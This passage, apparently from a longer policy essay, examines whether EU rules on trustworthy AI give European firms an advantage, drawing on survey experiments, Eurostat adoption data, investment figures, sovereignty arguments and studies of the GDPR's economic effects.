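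Newer evidence appears to support the price claim more strongly, but it comes from a question that made it easier for participants to say they would pay more. Pfeuffer showed participants two traffic-light labels and asked how much more, in per cent, they would pay for the product with the better one. The premium grew with the distance between the labels. An earlier experiment, which Pfeuffer described in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, found the same for labels that covered only data security and privacy. Asking people how much more they would pay suggests that they should pay more, and participants did not have to spend money or give up any other feature.

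When Castro's think tank asked Americans about a smart toaster, they were far less willing to pay extra. Some of the difference may come from comparing a toaster with a fridge, and Americans with Germans or Austrians, but it also suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Survey answers are at best a rough guide to what people will pay in a shop.

In Pfeuffer's experiment, the label improved participants' opinion of the product but not of its maker, which bears directly on the Commission's hope for a European brand. When participants rated the logos of the invented companies at the end, a company whose product had carried a green light did no better than one whose product had carried a red light. The data were about 25 times more likely if the label had no effect on the brand than if it had one. Pfeuffer points out that each logo had appeared with a label only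 once, and that people usually need several exposures before they connect the two. With a real brand, people would have years to make that connection.

Buyers may also see no need to pay more for a label because they think they already have what it promises, such as hiring software that has passed a fairness test. Pfeuffer cites a 2023 global survey by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues as evidence that people often assume, without good reason, that safeguards like the expert group's are already in place.

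### What holds firms back

Companies buy much of the AI that the Act regulates, and the best-known experiment on them conflicts with the uptake claim. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States, giving randomly chosen groups information about different proposed AI regulations before asking about adoption, budgets and hiring. Managers who read about regulation generally planned to adopt less AI, though rules for a particular industry or agency reduced planned adoption less than general rules did.

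Larsen reports in *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* that information about AI regulation made managers attach more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency, but that they also wanted less AI.

This result weakens the Commission's argument but does not refute it. The researchers told managers about rules, which imply extra work, rather than offering them a product that someone else had already certified. A personnel manager might dislike AI regulation and still prefer a certified hiring program. The respondents were also Americans considering proposals in 2019, before the EU had drafted its law and before generative AI had reached most offices. *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), a survey experiment with managers of Danish firms, looked at a different question and found that firms that saw risks in AI were more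 likely to support regulating it, though such firms could still delay buying the technology until the law is clear.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms directly why they do not use AI. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, gives the 2025 figures for EU firms with at least ten employees that had considered using it:

| Reason for not using AI | Share of firms that had considered it |
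|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% |
| Concern about breaching data protection and privacy | 52.7% |
| AI is not useful for the firm | 17.8% |

Firms could give more than one reason. Lack of skills is the most common by a wide margin, and certification would not give firms the engineers they need. The second and third reasons are closer to the Commission's concerns, but they are not quite the lack of trust that the White Paper described. A firm that worries about breaching data protection law may fully trust the software but doubt its own ability to use it lawfully. One likely source of that worry is the GDPR, which the Commission had presented in 2018 as a major step for building trust.

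The legal uncertainty among more than half of these firms can support either side of the debate about the AI Act. The Commission could attribute it to a lack of the clear rules it had promised them, and Draghi could attribute it to too many overlapping rules. The survey had no question about which laws the firms found unclear, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply in 2025.

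Ethics itself ranks much lower as a reason for not using AI. Euronews (2026) reported that 3.45% of European businesses cited ethical considerations, against 7.95% for data protection and 7.51% for legal uncertainty. These percentages are far smaller than those in the table, which are shares of firms that had considered AI, so only the order is comparable. Ethics ranked somewhat higher in a study of euro-area firms covered in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Among firms that used little or no AI, lack of skills was again the most common barrier, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems. Smaller firms were also more likely to regard AI as irrelevant to their business.

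Lists of this kind show what firms are thinking about, but not necessarily what would change their behaviour. A company may name skills because it has never got far enough with AI to encounter an ethical problem.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

A certificate's credibility depends on the authority behind it, and more people trust the EU to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 of them between January and April 2025, according to IT-Online, and surveyed Americans separately. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Trust in the EU was only slightly lower outside its borders, with a median of 48%, than in the nine member states surveyed,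 where the median was 54%. Americans trusted the EU about as much as their own country (43% and 44%).

Trust varied widely by country. About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU to regulate AI, but only around four in ten Greeks and Italians did. In Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, the share was roughly a third or less. In Nigeria, Kenya, India and Israel, at least six in ten trusted the United States to do so. A European mark might therefore impress buyers more in Canada or Australia, where most people trust the EU on AI, than in Brazil.

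Pew asked about regulators, not products. Someone can trust the EU to write good rules and still use an American chatbot, perhaps more comfortably because the EU regulates it. In that case, trust in the EU would raise the uptake of AI from everywhere.

The survey also does not show that trust in regulators makes people keener on AI. In Greece, 62% of those who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, against 30% of those who were more concerned. Pew Research Center found a similar pattern for trust in the United States and China, so people who are enthusiastic about AI tend to trust whoever is supposed to control it. Their enthusiasm may come first, or it may come from using AI regularly without problems, in which case use leads to trust, the reverse of the Commission's reasoning.

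Trust in AI and use of it do not always go together. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) compared Denmark and Romania and found that people in the two countries differ in how much they use generative AI but trust it to a similar degree.

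## What the market record shows

Denmark and Romania also had the highest and lowest shares of firms using AI in Eurostat's 2025 ranking, at 42% and 5.2% of firms with at least ten employees, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). Finland (37.8%) and Sweden (35%) came closest to Denmark, while Poland (8.4%) and Bulgaria (8.5%) were only slightly ahead of Romania. The GDPR and the AI Act apply equally in all these countries, so they cannot explain the eightfold difference between Denmark and Romania. AI use also varied widely by industry, with more than 60% of information and communication companies using it but generally fewer than 12% of those in construction, transport and hospitality.

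### Adoption before the rules

The share of EU firms using AI was 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023 and 20% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. This timing fits poorly with the uptake claim. The expert group published its guidelines in 2019 and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but use hardly changed over the next two years. It rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act*, link the growth to generative systems that "drastically lowered entry barriers for many firms". The Act's requirements for high-risk systems still do not apply, though the prospect of them might have reassured firms. Even so, many firms that decided against AI in 2025 cited legal uncertainty.

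American firms adopted AI at about the same rate as EU firms without an equivalent law. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17–20% of them used it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The two rates are not directly comparable because the American survey includes the smallest businesses, which Eurostat leaves out. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the American figure to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

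The European Investment Bank, the EU's lending institution, allowed a fairer comparison by putting the same questions to more than 12,000 EU firms and over 800 American ones between April and July 2025. The bank's *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition* (2025) reports that 37% of the EU firms and 36% of the American ones used generative AI. But among firms that used any AI, 81% of the American ones applied it in more than two activities, compared with 55% of the EU ones.

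These figures show no sign that trust rules have given Europe higher uptake, or of the slump that critics of regulation feared and the 2019 experiment with American managers seemed to predict.

Europe gains from using AI, whoever makes it. AI accounts for about 12% of the growth in EU firms' productivity since 2019, according to an EIB analysis covered by European Business Magazine. But the bank expects generative AI to make Europe more dependent on foreign technology. As with the hypothetical hospital in Lyon, uptake across Europe rises while foreign companies make many of the sales.

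### Models, money and computing power

American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Europe produced two, one from France and one from the United Kingdom, which is no longer in the EU. The research institute Epoch AI chooses the models by criteria such as technical advances and citations, so the list largely measures prominence. A small European company could make excellent hiring software without appearing on it. Still, if the "trustworthy AI" brand had won European producers customers and scale, some effect should by now be visible among the leading developers.

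The investment gap is just as wide. The Next Web (2026), citing the same index, reported that American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion. Byrne and colleagues put venture capital investment in 2023 at $68 billion in the United States, $15 billion in China and about $8 billion in the EU, which makes the American total more than eight times the EU's. Estimates that the Commission cited in 2018 put North America's lead over Europe at five- or sixfold. The two comparisons use different measures, but neither suggests that Europe has caught up.

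The Commission's 2018 goal of €20 billion a year in AI investment is still only a target for the end of the decade, according to Byrne and colleagues. Private investors put more than ten times that amount into American AI in 2025.

Chinese models trail the best American ones by less than three percentage points in performance, although China has a small fraction of the private investment that the United States has. The Chinese total leaves out state funding and what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own revenue, so the real funding gap is smaller. Even so, Europe's lack of venture capital cannot fully explain why it produced two notable models and China thirty.

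Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models is Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model on their own computers. Mistral shows that a European company can build large models, but one company provides little basis for a European brand.

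Computing capacity is even more concentrated. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint for raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. He warned that Europe risks falling further behind unless it acts immediately (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026). According to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), he gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up.

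Snabe still supports the thesis. His blueprint lists a "focus on safety" among Europe's strengths, after industrial expertise and high-quality data, and it recommends certifying AI models. But he wants simpler rules, and he treats trustworthiness as one factor alongside computing power, chips and finance.

Some independent experts expect less of European producers. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) covers both a European project to build the most capable models and guaranteed access to foreign ones, but it concentrates on access because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. If Europe follows this advice, it will negotiate for the most advanced systems as a customer, and its bargaining power will matter more than its reputation for ethics.

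### What buyers choose

American companies have recently had to choose between domestic models and cheaper Chinese ones. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. According to The Record, companies adopted them because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs warned that the trend was a security risk and wanted to bar such models from federal contract work.

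This roughly matches Castro's prediction that price and quality would continue to decide what people buy. But the evidence covers American firms choosing general-purpose models, and a hospital buying diagnostic software may choose differently. The expert group's definition of trustworthiness also includes good performance. The report does undermine the hope that a model's country of origin will put off buyers who like its price.

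So far, the market leaders have not visibly lost customers by being secretive about how they build their models. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now among the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training data size for several of their largest systems. A European rival could in principle stand out by disclosing more.

The difference claim also requires European models to actually be more trustworthy. In 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow turned the AI Act's requirements into a set of tests called COMPL-AI and ran them on a dozen language models. Reuters reported that Claude 3 Opus, from the American company Anthropic, had the highest average score, at 0.89 out of 1. A Mistral model scored 0.38 on resistance to prompt hijacking, in which an attacker disguises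 a harmful instruction as a legitimate one. This is the right kind of comparison for testing the claim, and it did not favour Europe, although the models are now obsolete and Mistral is only one European company.

### Trust or sovereignty

European vendors advertise trust. Byrne and colleagues name the translation company DeepL and the German developer Aleph Alpha among start-ups whose products are meant to reflect European privacy and ethical standards. These companies often promise customers something more specific than ethics. DeepL, for example, tells paying customers that it will not train its models on their texts.

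Mistral's customers seem to care most about control over where its models run. HSBC announced a partnership with Mistral in December 2025 and planned to run the models on its own systems. The French armed forces ministry signed an agreement with Mistral under which the models run on French-controlled infrastructure. Neither arrangement depends on Mistral's models being fairer or easier to explain than American ones.

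This selling point is usually called sovereignty, meaning control over where data is stored, who can read it and which country's courts can demand it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require American companies to hand over data stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach the American authorities without France's consent. An American system could have this problem even if it met all seven of the expert group's requirements, and a European system hosted in France could avoid it despite being biased and opaque.

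Sovereignty supports the home-advantage claim better than ethics does, because an American company can earn a CE mark but cannot easily change its nationality, although the large cloud providers now sell "sovereign" services through European subsidiaries. Politicians have also moved toward sovereignty. In June 2026 the Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty, which The Irish Times' *Europe is finally flexing its innovation muscles* (2026) welcomed as a shift away from "defensive regulation".

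However, sovereignty is a weak selling point outside Europe. A Brazilian ministry that wants to keep its data out of foreign hands has little reason to prefer a French supplier to an American one. A downloadable Chinese model also lets a buyer keep its data on its own machines, so Mistral has competition even for buyers who want that control.

Aleph Alpha's history shows how hard it is to build a business on being European. The company had promoted explainable AI and sovereignty, and in 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding from backers including Bosch and SAP. In 2024 it shifted from competing in large language models to selling software that helps companies and governments use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough as a business model.

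Companies do not seem eager to earn certification under the AI Act, as they would be if it were valuable to them. Byrne and colleagues describe firms that review their products to see whether a redesign would take them out of the high-risk category. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They may have objected to unclear rules and missing standards more than to the Act's aim, but they were among the companies the rules were supposed to help.

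### The GDPR as a precedent

The GDPR, which the Commission had considered a competitive advantage, is the closest thing to a past test of this claim. Economists have since measured some of the regulation's effects.

The largest reported effect concerns smartphone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, they estimated that the law would reduce the benefit to users by about a third in the long run.

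Many of the apps that left may have been little used or careless with data, in which case the law worked as intended. The fall in new apps is more troubling. Developers cannot tell in advance which app will succeed, so fewer new apps mean fewer successful ones. But the GDPR covered every app offered to Europeans, so it is hard to find an unaffected group for comparison, and the estimates depend heavily on the timing of the changes.

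Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. In their first working paper, published that year, they estimated that the law had reduced the weekly number of EU deals by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%, relative to the United States. The comparison is reliable only if investment in both places would have followed similar trends without the GDPR, because an American boom with another cause would look like a European decline. The results also cover only the law's first months, when investors were least certain how regulators would apply it.

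A third study, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised market concentration by 17%, and the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew. Europeans had hoped the GDPR would restrain American companies, but at least briefly it strengthened them against smaller rivals.

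By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, although the effect persisted in advertising. Other findings are milder too. Zhuo, Huffaker and colleagues (2021) found no visible effect on the agreements through which internet networks connect to each other. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied a company that collects data for travel websites. It could no longer observe about 12.5% of consumers after the GDPR let them opt out, but advertisers valued the rest more, which made up for part of the loss.

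The GDPR may have been worth these costs, since its main purpose was to protect a fundamental right. But none of the studies found the commercial advantage the Commission had predicted.

### Exporting the rules

The GDPR did spread beyond the EU. Many countries wrote similar laws, and some multinational companies changed their products worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford had named this process the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI Act would spread the same way.

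Siegmann and Anderljung distinguished two ways EU rules could spread abroad. In a *de facto* effect, companies sell EU-compliant products outside the EU because maintaining two versions would cost more. This is most likely when the EU market is too large to abandon, its rules are the strictest, regulators are competent, demand does not fall much when compliance raises prices, and developers would have to separate the two versions early in the design. They expected this effect for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but less for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. In a *de jure* effect, other governments adopt similar laws. They thought this particularly likely among the EU's close trading partners, and more likely in China than in the United States.

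Other governments' actions partly support the second forecast. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" systems, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI by risk. In Canada, a bill with similar ideas lapsed in January 2025, and Japan passed a law without penalties that year. Colorado adopted rules for high-risk AI in 2024 and then postponed them. The EU has also delayed its own high-risk rules, which gives other governments less reason to hurry.

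The *de facto* forecast is harder to judge, because companies do not yet have to build high-risk systems to the EU's requirements. The early signs are mixed. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, as did Mistral. But Byrne and colleagues report that some firms have explored offering one version in the EU and a less restricted one elsewhere, which would prevent a Brussels effect.

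If the EU succeeds in exporting its rules, it could also weaken the "made in Europe" brand. If a Californian company sells its EU-compliant medical software everywhere, buyers worldwide get trustworthy AI from California. If South Korea enforces comparable standards, a developer in Seoul can make the same promise as one in Munich. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that customers may treat EU compliance as a sign of trustworthiness, but companies outside Europe can comply too.

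European companies would still gain something. Their foreign rivals would bear similar costs, and a company that already followed the rules at home could enter new markets with less extra work. That would reduce a disadvantage and perhaps give European companies a temporary lead, but not a lasting advantage.

### Capital, fragmentation and talent

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford attributes Europe's weakness in technology to the lack of a true single digital market, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws and attitudes that punish failure, and a poor record of attracting foreign talent. She rejects regulation as the explanation. A European start-up may have to deal with many languages and legal systems to reach as many customers as an American one has at home. If it grows, it often has to turn to American investors for the larger sums it needs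 later.

Much of the record supports her. Europe already lagged far behind in AI investment before the GDPR applied. In the EIB survey, 62% of European firms considered the EU's internal market fragmented and 79% named a shortage of skilled workers as a barrier to investment. Draghi's report counted 147 European start-ups that were founded between 2008 and 2021 and reached a value of $1 billion. Of these, 40 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

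Bradford's argument counts strongly against the view that deregulation alone would produce a European OpenAI. It is compatible with the GDPR studies, since a law can impose real costs without being the main cause of a lag that began earlier. But it defends regulation without supporting the thesis, because rules that did not cause Europe's weakness may still give European companies no advantage.

In a market analysis published by the Big Data Value Association, Byrne and co-authors from the German research centre DFKI, Volkswagen and several universities argue that early experience with the AI Act gives European firms a "first-mover" advantage. They expect it to matter most in healthcare, finance and manufacturing, where mistakes have serious consequences and Europe has established companies. They think the advantage will last only if Europe provides capital for growing companies, computing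 infrastructure and shared data, and makes compliance easier for small firms.

They also see a new market in tools that detect bias, explain decisions or document compliance. One estimate they cite put worldwide sales of AI governance and risk management products at about $2.1 billion in 2023. Another valued the AI governance market at only $0.9 billion in 2024, so the market's boundaries are uncertain. European specialists may do well in it, but they will compete with global consultancies such as Accenture, which introduced a service of this kind in 2024.

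Byrne and colleagues describe the idea that compliance can become a market advantage as an assumption whose outcome is "uncertain". They also acknowledge that no independent data exist on the growth of trustworthy AI as a separate market.
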